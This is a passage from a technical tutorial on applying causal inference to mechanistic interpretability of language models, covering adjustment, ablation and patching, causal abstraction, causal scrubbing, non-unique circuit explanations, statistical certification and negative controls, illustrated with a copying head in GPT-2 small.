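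All three can occur in the copying experiment. The fourth word's frequency is a common cause if H responds more strongly to frequent words and GPT-2 also assigns them higher probability for reasons unrelated to H. A later MLP is a mediator if H changes the MLP's activation and that activation changes the answer. A right answer is a collider if H and another head, G, can both produce it.

To adjust for a variable is to compare only cases in which it has the same value, and whether this helps depends on the variable's place in the graph:

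- Adjusting for a common cause removes a false association.
- Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect one wanted to measure. If H worked entirely through one later MLP, H would seem to do nothing among prompts on which that MLP had the same activation.
- Adjusting for a collider creates an association that was not there before.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to condition on a confounder can cause bias, as can conditioning on a collider.

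The back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. A back-door path from H to the answer starts with an arrow into H. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) say in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* that a set of variables meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that H affects. Blocking the back-door paths removes the spurious association. Excluding whatever H affects leaves H's own effect intact and, according to *Causal and Probabilistic Reasoning*, keeps the adjustment from creating new spurious paths.

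### Adjusting for word frequency

If word frequency meets the criterion, the effect of setting H to state a is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_f P(y | a, f) P(f)

where y is a right answer and f is whether the fourth word is frequent or rare.

We can derive the formula by considering an experimenter who sets H. This deletes the arrows into H but doesn't change P(f), the share of prompts with each kind of word, or P(y | a, f), the chance of a right answer given H's state and the kind of word. Because H's state no longer depends on the word, the experimenter averages P(y | a, f) over frequent and rare words, weighting by P(f). An ordinary comparison averages the same chances but weights them by P(f | a), the share of each kind of word among prompts where H happens to be in that state.

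Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts have a frequent fourth word. H is active on 80% of those and on 20% of the rest. GPT-2 is right on 90% of the frequent-word prompts and 50% of the others, whatever H does. (These numbers are invented. GPT-2 small is right on 99.5% of Huang's prompts, which leaves little variation in accuracy to explain.)

| Fourth word | Right when H is active | Right when H is inactive |
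|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Rare | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

Going by the bottom row, H seems to raise accuracy by 24 percentage points. But 80% of the prompts with H active have frequent words, compared with 20% of the prompts with H inactive. The formula gives both kinds of word a weight of one half:

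- H active: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- H inactive: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The effect of H is therefore zero. Confounding can even make an effect appear reversed. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a drug looks harmful in the pooled data, but adjusting for gender shows that it raises the recovery rate from 78% to 83%.

The answer of zero depends on the graph being correct. If H and GPT-2's accuracy both depend on another feature of the word that the graph omits, the adjusted effect could be too high or too low, and the table would not show the error.

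### How dropping wrong answers creates an association

Many researchers analyse only the prompts that the model gets right. Suppose heads H and G each copy the fourth word on half of the prompts, independently of each other, and GPT-2 answers correctly unless both fail. Each of the four combinations of success and failure then covers a quarter of the prompts.

Across all prompts, G succeeds half the time whether or not H does. Dropping the wrong answers removes the quarter of prompts where both fail. G still succeeds on half of the prompts where H succeeds, but now succeeds on every remaining prompt where H fails. The correlation between their successes falls from 0 to −0.5. G looks like a backup that switches on when H fails, as in self-repair, although the two heads never interact.

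The same thing happens in medicine. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections are unrelated in the population, a patient at the clinic without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because patients come to the clinic for a reason. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, argue that recruitment into large health studies, and dropout from them, can also create such associations, though many assume that selection has little effect on associations. Adjusting for every common cause would not prevent this.

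The size of the correlation that filtering creates depends on how many prompts the filter removes. On Huang's prompts, it would remove one in 200. If two independent, equally reliable heads produced that 99.5% accuracy, filtering would create a correlation between them of only about −0.07.

### What setting an activation cuts

Overwriting H's activation cuts every arrow into H at once. The main advantage of intervening over adjusting is that the researcher doesn't need to identify the confounders first. In the word-frequency example, GPT-2 would be right on 70% of prompts with H set to either state, even if the researcher had never thought of word frequency.

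Some interventions remove fewer arrows from the causal graph than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues also weaken layers by multiplying the outputs of their heads by a number below one, but the weakened outputs still depend on the prompt. The experiment can measure the effect of the multiplier, which the researcher controls, but it does not set the outputs to particular values.

In other cases, one cannot change a variable on its own. The shares of attention that H gives to different positions sum to one, so raising the share for "cloud" lowers at least one other share, and the graph should treat the shares as one node. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports a broader objection by Grimsley and colleagues that one cannot intervene on attention while keeping all the other variables the same. The objection holds for these shares, but taken literally it is too strict, since an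 intervention is supposed to change whatever lies downstream.

Zhu and colleagues' main method takes a prompt with contradictory text and replaces a hidden state with the state from a matching prompt without the contradiction. They say any remaining change in the answer is then "attributable solely to the conflict mechanism" that the head mediates. This would follow if confounding through the arrows into h were the only problem, but the intervention leaves the rest of the graph in place.

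### What it leaves in place

The replacement value has its own causes. When a researcher patches in H's activation from a second prompt, the activation carries everything H computed there, which may be a lot, because attention heads almost always have several functions, according to Mueller and colleagues. Suppose H does not copy, but makes frequent words more likely whenever the fourth word is frequent. Patching from a prompt whose fourth word is frequent into one whose fourth word is rare would then move the answer towards the frequent word, just as copying would. If the two words were equally frequent, we would expect a change only if H copies. Zhu and colleagues' paired prompts share an image and a question, but their conclusion also requires that the accompanying texts differ only in the contradiction.

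Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they merge two quantities into one variable. In an example from *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), some neural activity delays a person's response while other activity increases attention. It is hard to explain slow reactions from the average of the two alone, because different mixtures can produce the same average. Describing an intervention as "H represents piano" creates the same problem, because many activations could fit that description and might affect the answer differently.

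In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing one feature moves several concepts. They labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy), and found the sparse-autoencoder feature that best tracked each concept. They then set each feature to five times its maximum and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts moved. Their selectivity score divides the movement of the intended concept by the summed movement of the unrelated ones. Across two models and three kinds of autoencoder, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects together were usually larger than the intended effect. But the sum covers several concepts, so each unrelated concept may have moved less than the intended one. Five times the maximum is also a very strong intervention, and weaker ones might be more selective.

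Components after H also react to the change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The paper attributes the difference to sudden silencing disrupting downstream circuits. An ablated network with fixed weights cannot relearn the task, so an ablation study can only measure the equivalent of sudden silencing.

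Zhu and colleagues write that zeroing a head causes no compensatory redistribution among the remaining heads. This is true of heads in the same layer, which work in parallel, but later heads can compensate, which is called self-repair. When a later component responds to H's new value, its response is part of H's total effect. Zeroing H can also do damage by feeding later layers an abnormal activation, but that damage is weak evidence of what H normally does. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell assume that interventions have no such side effects and say that any exceptions must appear in the model. For zero ablation, that means adding a node for abnormal input to later layers, with an arrow to it from the replacement value and an arrow from it to the output.

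H may also affect the answer along paths outside the claim. It could raise the logit of "cloud" directly or change where a later head attends, and ablation measures the total effect over all paths. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu name two assumptions that patching studies usually leave unstated. The first is that the tested components account for every causal path, and the second is that patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten papers and found that six discussed their assumptions in part and none had a section on them. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

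Testing the links of a path separately also does not establish the path, because causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. An earlier head, P, can affect H, and H can affect the answer, without P affecting the answer. This would happen if P changed H's output along one direction and the answer depended on another. Mueller also warns that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are independently sufficient, as with two heads that can each do the copying alone.

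Finally, the way prompts are selected can still bias the result of an intervention. Suppose GPT-2 gets 70% of prompts right, and ablating H turns 5% of all prompts from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays at 70%, but a researcher who kept only the prompts that GPT-2 originally got right would see accuracy fall from 100% to 93%, because this filter removes every prompt that the ablation corrected.

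### When two features never vary apart

Adjustment needs prompts in every cell of the table. If H were active on all the frequent-word prompts and on none of the others, two of the four cells would be empty. The formula uses GPT-2's accuracy on rare-word prompts with H active, but there would be no such prompts. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also write the formula in a form that divides by P(a | f), which would be zero here. P(a | f) must be above zero, a requirement statisticians call overlap or positivity.

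A nearly empty cell is also a problem. If H were active on 1% of the 500 rare-word prompts, the accuracy in that cell would be computed from five prompts, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50%. The formula would still give that cell half the weight in the estimate for H active. If the cell were empty but H varied among the frequent-word prompts, the researcher could still estimate H's effect for frequent words and limit the claim to those.

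Adjusting for more detail can leave nothing to compare. The textbook's basic rule is to adjust for all the direct causes of the variable under study. For H, these are the contents of the residual stream that it reads. They completely determine its activation, so H never varies among prompts with identical contents. An analysis can therefore adjust only for coarser features, such as word frequency. This relies on the assumption that whatever else makes H vary among words of similar frequency does not affect the answer by another route.

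Intervening restores overlap between H and the prompt, because a researcher can activate H on a rare-word prompt. But it does not separate two features that always occur together in the prompts that supply the replacement values, so patching among Huang's prompts cannot separate the fourth word from the word before the full stop. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of examples, no analysis of those examples can show which of the two a representation is about.

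Changing the prompts often solves this. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request is responding to toxicity or to something that accompanies it, such as the mention of a demographic group. If every toxic prompt in a dataset mentions a group and no harmless prompt does, the researcher needs to add harmless prompts that mention one and toxic prompts that do not. Mueller, Lee and colleagues note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make it theoretically possible.

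Some features cannot vary independently, whatever prompts a researcher chooses. The word "cloud", for example, has a fixed frequency in GPT-2's training text. A researcher can test whether H distinguishes the words themselves by comparing different words of equal frequency, but comparing the same word at two frequencies would require another model trained on different text.

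## Checking the graph against the network

A researcher who has drawn a causal graph for head H can test it against GPT-2. The easiest tests need only the architecture. Others use recorded activations, and the ones that take the most work need new runs with some activations changed.

### Cycles, order and paths

In a single forward pass, a transformer computes each activation from earlier ones, so a graph of that pass should not contain a cycle. If it does, one of its nodes is probably too coarse. Suppose a researcher merges a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 7 into one node called "the copying heads", and gives a layer 5 head its own node. The layer 5 head takes input from the layer 4 head and feeds the layer 7 head, so arrows run both ways between the two nodes. Splitting the merged node removes the cycle. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that simplifying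 a model often creates cycles like this.

Arrows between heads must also run from an earlier layer to a later one, and never to an earlier position. Each arrow needs a path in the network too. An MLP at "cloud" cannot directly affect an MLP at the second "lamp", so a graph of direct effects should include the attention head that carries the information between them.

A path in the wiring may still have no effect. Geiger and colleagues count Y as a direct cause of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes X. In the small network by Makelov and colleagues, whose output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, h1 is not a cause of the output because its weight is zero. But h2 is a cause even though it is always zero in normal use, because the definition includes settings that no input produces. Most connections that GPT-2's wiring allows would probably meet this definition,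 so structural checks rule out impossible arrows but leave thousands of possible ones.

### Independences in recorded activations

Suppose the graph has H affecting the answer Y only through a later component M, with no common causes to adjust for. Then, among prompts on which M has the same activation, H's activation should tell us nothing more about the answer:

Y ⊥ H | M

This test needs no interventions, but it works badly on neural networks because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out, they have no randomness of their own. All the variation comes from the choice of inputs. M's activation is a long list of numbers that will usually differ between any two prompts, so the researcher has no prompts with the same M to compare. The researcher can group prompts with similar values of M, but M still varies within each group, and H may predict the answer through that variation even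 if the graph is correct.

Deterministic computation also creates independences that the graph does not imply. Suppose M's activation is always twice H's. Once we know either activation, the other adds no information about the answer, even if it affects the answer. We therefore can't tell from the records whether H acts through M or acts directly while M does nothing.

Effects can also cancel. If H raises the logit of "cloud" by 1.5 directly and lowers it by 1.5 through a counterweight, H and the logit may show no association even though two paths connect them. Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights, so this is a realistic possibility. Finding an expected independence is therefore only weak support for the graph, but a dependence that the graph rules out is worth investigating because an arrow may be missing.

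### Changing the head while holding M fixed

The more direct test is to change H while preventing M from responding. This test comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of the routes by which a cause has its effect. Mueller and colleagues base their account of interpretability on that field.

1. Run GPT-2 on the prompt about the cloud and record M's activation.
2. Run it again with H's activation from the prompt about the piano, and let all later components respond. The change in the output is the total effect.
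3. Repeat step 2, but overwrite M with the activation from step 1. Any change that remains reached the output without going through M.

Suppose H's total effect on the log-odds of "piano" against "cloud" is 1.0, and 0.3 remains when M is held fixed. H then also affects the answer through a path that doesn't go through M, perhaps by writing to the logits directly or through another head, so the graph needs another arrow.

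It does not follow that 70% of the effect goes through M. To measure that route, the researcher would leave H alone and give M the activation it had in step 2. These invented numbers show what could happen:

| H's activation | M's activation | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| From "cloud" run | From "cloud" run | 0 |
| Patched from "piano" | From "cloud" run | 0.3 |
| From "cloud" run | As in step 2 | 0.5 |
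| Patched from "piano" | As in step 2 | 1.0 |

The separate changes add up to 0.8. The other 0.2 appears only when both components change, so it belongs to neither route alone. The direct effect of H therefore depends on M, and is 0.3 with M at its original value and 0.5 with M at its new value. Such interactions are common in transformers, partly because the final normalisation rescales all contributions together. Shares can also be negative or exceed 100%. For example, if M counteracts H, H might add 1.4 directly and subtract 0.4 through M.

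Step 3 also puts the network in an unusual state, with H's activation from one prompt and M's from another. Some of the remaining 0.3 could come from that mismatch.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a whole proposed algorithm. They state which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding part always have matching results.

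Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that takes four shapes and returns "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. On the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "false". The last two shapes of the source input are both triangles. If we replace the algorithm's variable for the second pair with its value on the source input, the answer becomes "true". An interchange intervention makes the same replacement in the network by patching in the source input's activations that correspond to this variable.

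Geiger and colleagues wrote a network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two. The network matched the algorithm on all of them. Real networks have too many inputs for this, so researchers sample pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

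IIA = (1/n) Σ_i 1[N(b_i; h ← h(s_i)) = A(b_i; v ← v(s_i))]

b_i and s_i are the base and source inputs in pair i, N is the network's answer, and A is the algorithm's answer. The arrow means replacing the activation h, or the variable v, with its value on the source input. The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise.

The simplest algorithm for H has one variable, the fourth word, and outputs it. Suppose we test ten pairs of prompts and GPT-2 gives the algorithm's answer on seven, so the IIA is 0.7. If the base and source have the same fourth word in four of the pairs, the algorithm's answer for those pairs is the original answer, and GPT-2 would also pass if we patched a head that does nothing. If GPT-2 passed all four, it passed only three of the six pairs that test H, or 50%. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA is just ordinary accuracy in the extreme case where every base is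 its own source. On a task with two equally common answers, an IIA of 50% may also be no better than chance.

The result depends on which part of the network the researcher matches to the variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of early work, because researchers who test the wrong matches may miss real structure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the match instead. It trains a rotation of the activations so that patching produces the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The rotation allows a variable to be spread over many neurons. Researchers can also keep the match fixed and train the network to pass the patching test, which is one way to plant a known circuit.

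### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually predict that the model will give a new answer. In causal scrubbing, they make every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, and predict that the model's average performance will stay the same. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it as an algorithm for scoring hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the parts combine.

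Suppose the hypothesis is that GPT-2's answer depends only on H, and that H's output depends only on the fourth word.

1. Choose a reference prompt, such as "river stone lamp cloud . river stone lamp".
2. Start at the output and consider what feeds into it. For H, choose a random prompt with the same fourth word, such as "apple train glass cloud . apple train glass". For everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, choose any random prompt.
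3. Work backwards from H in the same way. If the hypothesis includes an earlier component that feeds H, choose a new prompt that agrees with H's prompt on whatever the component is supposed to compute.
4. Run the network with these substitutions, and calculate its loss on the reference prompt's right answer.
5. Repeat this for many reference prompts and compare the average loss with the unmodified model's.

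An early component may feed several later ones and have to be run on a different prompt for each route. The procedure therefore treats the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the component for each route.

The appendix *Causal scrubbing* measures the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

recovered = 100 × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the right answers among the prompts. If L_shuffled is 10, the model's loss is 2 and the scrubbed loss is 4, the hypothesis recovers 75%. The score is not really a fraction, because it can be negative or exceed 100%.

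The appendix recommends replacing activations with values from random prompts rather than zeros or means, partly because of backup components. A network trained with dropout, which zeroes random components, might normally use M1 and M2 but switch to M3 when M2 is zero. Zeroing M2 then does little damage, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a misleading value without triggering the backup, and the resulting drop in performance shows that M2 matters.

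### Which wrong hypotheses pass

Researchers have tested causal scrubbing on small computation graphs that they wrote themselves, so they knew which hypotheses were wrong. One graph added four digits from left to right. The researchers tried all 24 orders as hypotheses, with 10,000 resamples. The correct order had zero loss, as did the order with the first two digits swapped, because swapping them doesn't change the first sum. The other orders had higher loss, which generally rose with the number of steps they got wrong.

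A vague hypothesis also passed causal scrubbing. The graph calculated whether 1/x0 < 1/x1, and the hypothesis was that it calculated whether x0 > x1. The two comparisons always give the same answer for the positive numbers in the test, so the scrubbed loss was zero. The hypothesis is right about the result but leaves out the reciprocals, and causal scrubbing can test intermediate steps only if the hypothesis includes them.

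Scrubbing missed a more serious error when the researchers used a model that performs badly. The task was XOR, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model always returned the first bit. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second, so scrubbing kept the second bit and replaced the first with a random value.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
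|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes two inputs worse and two better, and the average error stays at 0.5. The researchers call this cancellation.

This model does no better than chance, but cancellation can also happen in models that do. Another graph added three digits and a final number that was either 1 or −1, then mistakenly added 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the final number did not matter. Resampling that number left the error at 2 half the time, raised it to 4 a quarter of the time and lowered it to 0 a quarter of the time. The average error was still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled answers, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

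Cancellation can occur only if the model's loss can fall on some inputs. If the loss is already zero on every input, scrubbing can only raise it. GPT-2 small gets almost all of Huang's prompts right, so cancellation could hardly affect its accuracy, but the log-probability of the right word can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The synthetic tests do not show how often cancellation occurs in trained networks.

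A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, a model has to guess the last bit of a scrambled number. It guesses on easy rounds, where a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, where a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, it outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess on easy rounds and the correct answer on hard ones. Scrubbing replaces each hard round with a random round that has the same answer according to the hypothesis. Half of the replacements are easy rounds on which the model guesses the bit that the hard round needs. This raises the average score on hard rounds from 0 to 5, and the overall average from 0.25 to about 2.6.

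Comparing the output on each prompt before and after scrubbing would expose many of these errors. In the addition example, the output changes by 1 on average even though the average error stays the same. *Causal scrubbing* uses average loss instead, because a hypothesis would also have to explain random noise in the model to match every output. Even matching every output would not prove a hypothesis correct. If three components contribute s, s and −s, a circuit containing only the first gives exactly the right output but omits two components that matter.

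The appendix also proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition greatly changes the predicted performance, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would catch the counterexamples in the appendix, but nobody had worked out how to combine two hypotheses whose graphs have incompatible shapes. The appendix also includes a conjecture that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

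### When several graphs pass

Even if every test works as intended, more than one graph may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. In it they found 85 circuits that each got every answer right on their own, and on average 536 ways of interpreting each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Two different algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with 159 successful placements between them.

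The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

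These counts may overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra neuron, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. A network with redundant parts might also contain several working circuits. But the two algorithms are not duplicates, because they compute XOR through different intermediate steps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identify a different source of ambiguity. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, to match activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that solves it, given some conditions:

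- the possible inputs are countable, as text is;
- each layer's activations are different for every input;
- in each layer, some activation produces each possible answer;
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input that produced an activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

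In experiments, the match did not require a network that could do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

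One reply is to allow only linear maps. That would have exposed the random models here, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not. It also would not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons without any learned map and still found thousands of competing explanations.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof relies on extreme overfitting and does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data. But their experiments measured IIA on held-out examples, which makes overfitting a weaker objection to their results. A map might still fail on new kinds of prompts, so testing it on those would be more informative than testing it on another sample from the same distribution.

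Others may accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only while the rival graphs also make the same predictions. Two circuits that give the same answers on the prompts tested so far might behave differently on others, and a researcher who wants to know what GPT-2 will do on those needs to choose between the circuits. Picking the simplest is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these networks.

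### Guarantees for interventional tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the idea of a circuit into formal hypotheses and tested published circuits against them statistically. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) deals with sampling error. It treats a score such as IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, then calculates a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

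n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. The paper recommends a version that narrows faster when the scores vary little, which cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in its experiments. A researcher who scans all 144 heads and reports the best should also divide the allowed error probability, δ, by 144.

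The choice of interventions can affect a fidelity estimate more than sampling error does. One experiment kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer of an image classifier and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between images. The best method had an estimated fidelity of 0.990 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Both estimates are valid, but they measure fidelity under different rates of swapping.

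Precise estimates also do not show which circuit is right. On IOI, circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered 96% to 97% of GPT-2's behaviour. The 3-head circuit took 110 tests to certify at 90% or more, and the 13-head circuit took 102. The paper acknowledges that its method deals with estimation and cannot show that an explanation captures the true causal structure.

To choose between rival graphs, a researcher needs interventions for which the graphs predict different results. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for them. The procedure starts with every candidate model that fits the observations. It repeatedly runs an intervention for which the remaining models' predictions differ, then discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models make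 the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, those predictions are all correct, even if several models remain.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images of three coloured digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to use, and the label was whether the selected digit was at least 5. In the observed images, high digits were close to red and low digits close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images, but when the experimenters edited one digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time.

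The team then audited 18 networks built so that one unit represented each digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. In the 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, all the procedure's guarantees were correct.

The guarantees can fail without warning when all the candidates share a mistake. In three networks, the choice of which digit to look at bypassed the unit that was supposed to represent the first digit. All the candidates predicted that setting this unit would have an effect, but it had none. Because they all made the same prediction, testing it could not help the procedure choose between them. When the permitted interventions included setting the unit, 97% of runs at the highest resource limit ended with an invalid guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these invalid guarantees.

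A researcher studying H could list the rival explanations in the same way: H copies the fourth word, G copies it, or H copies whatever precedes the full stop. After finding interventions that distinguish them, the researcher should add some random ones, in case all three explanations are wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues give the number needed as ln(1/β)/ρ, where ρ is the share of permitted interventions that would reveal the mistake and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. If 5% of interventions would reveal the mistake, about 60 random ones give a 95% chance of detecting it.

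## Choosing and running controls

A researcher who finds that ablating head H lowers the probability of "cloud" needs to know how often the same analysis would give that result if H did not copy. The researcher can estimate this by running the analysis on negative controls, cases where there is good reason to think the claimed effect is absent. A control accounts for only the confounds that affect it as much as they affect the real experiment, so one control is rarely enough.

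| Control | In the copying experiment | Confound it deals with | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched components | Ablate random heads from the same layer as H | Ablating any head in that layer does damage | H matters for every task |
| Off-target task | Ablate H on a task that needs no copying | H matters for every task | H supports copying without doing it |
| Held-out prompts | Choose H on one set of prompts and measure it on another | H came top partly by chance | Both sets have the same flaw, such as the full stop |
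| Random directions | Patch random directions that disturb GPT-2 equally | Any disturbance of that size changes the answer | Many other directions work nearly as well |
| Shuffled labels | Train the probe after reassigning the fourth words among prompts at random | The probe scores well without any information about the word | The information comes straight from the prompt |
| Randomised network | Train the probe on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights | The information comes straight from the prompt | GPT-2 learned to carry the information but does not use it |
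| Repeated runs | Repeat the search for H on resampled prompts and with other settings | The choice of H depends on the sample or the settings | Every run has the same confound |

### Ablating the right numbers

None of these controls helps if the code does not ablate H. Huang found this fault in an existing, unaudited implementation.

In each attention layer of GPT-2 small, the 12 heads produce 64 numbers each. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by one large matrix, made up of the heads' W_O matrices side by side. It then adds the result, also 768 numbers, to the residual stream. Each number in the result is a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs, so the correct way to ablate one head is to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the numbers in the result.

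Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, a = 3 and b = 1, and its output is

(a + 2b, 2a − b) = (5, 5)

The correct way to ablate the first head is to set a to zero, which gives (2, −1). Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives (0, 5). This leaves in the 6 that the first head added to the second number, and removes the 2 that the second head added to the first number.

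Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the effects under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. No head was among the five with the largest effects under both methods. The results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001.

The faulty method still changes the logits and produces a ranking, so its results look normal. Matched controls may not reveal the problem, because the same code ablates the control heads. Huang therefore runs automatic tests before each experiment to confirm that the intervention zeroes the requested numbers on the input side of the multiplication, leaves the others unchanged, and can be completely undone.

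### A metric with room to change

Accuracy can fail to show an ablation's effect even when the ablation is done correctly. GPT-2 small gets nearly every copying prompt right but none of a set of addition problems. No ablation can lower the 0% score on addition, and an ablation lowers the near-100% score on copying only if it makes some other word more likely than the right one.

The log-probability of the right answer does not have this problem. On the copying prompts it averages −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or a probability of about 44%. An ablation that lowers it by 0.41 nats cuts the probability by a third, to about 29%, but "cloud" could easily remain the most likely word. Huang used log-probability to choose heads and to measure their effects.

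### Matched heads and an off-target task

Huang divided 200 copying prompts into two halves, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured them on the second. Ablating one of these heads worsened the model's predictions by 0.412 nats on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474. The ranking of the 144 heads was almost identical in the two halves, so the choice of heads was not specific to the first 100 prompts.

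The first control was 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. The second was 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five, but excluding those five. Their average effect was 0.051 nats. No set in either group reached 0.412.

The second control tests whether most of these heads matter only because they are in the first two layers. Ablating other heads in those layers does little damage, so being in an early layer does not explain the effect.

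The five heads might still matter for any text. To test this, Huang ablated them on the addition problems and subtracted the effect on addition from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the effect on addition was about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to reporting a single larger run with 500 examples per task. In that run, ablating the five heads again had a larger effect than ablating either set of matched controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. Huang therefore claims that ablating these heads affects copying, but does not claim that the effect is specific to copying.

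The same comparison gave a clear positive result in DistilGPT2, with a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001, so the test can detect specificity. But addition is a poor off-target task for GPT-2. The correct answers have an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%, and a drop of 0.27 nats from there may not mean the same as an equal drop from 44%. A task that GPT-2 does well without copying would be a better comparison. Huang did not try other tasks.

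### The dead salmon test

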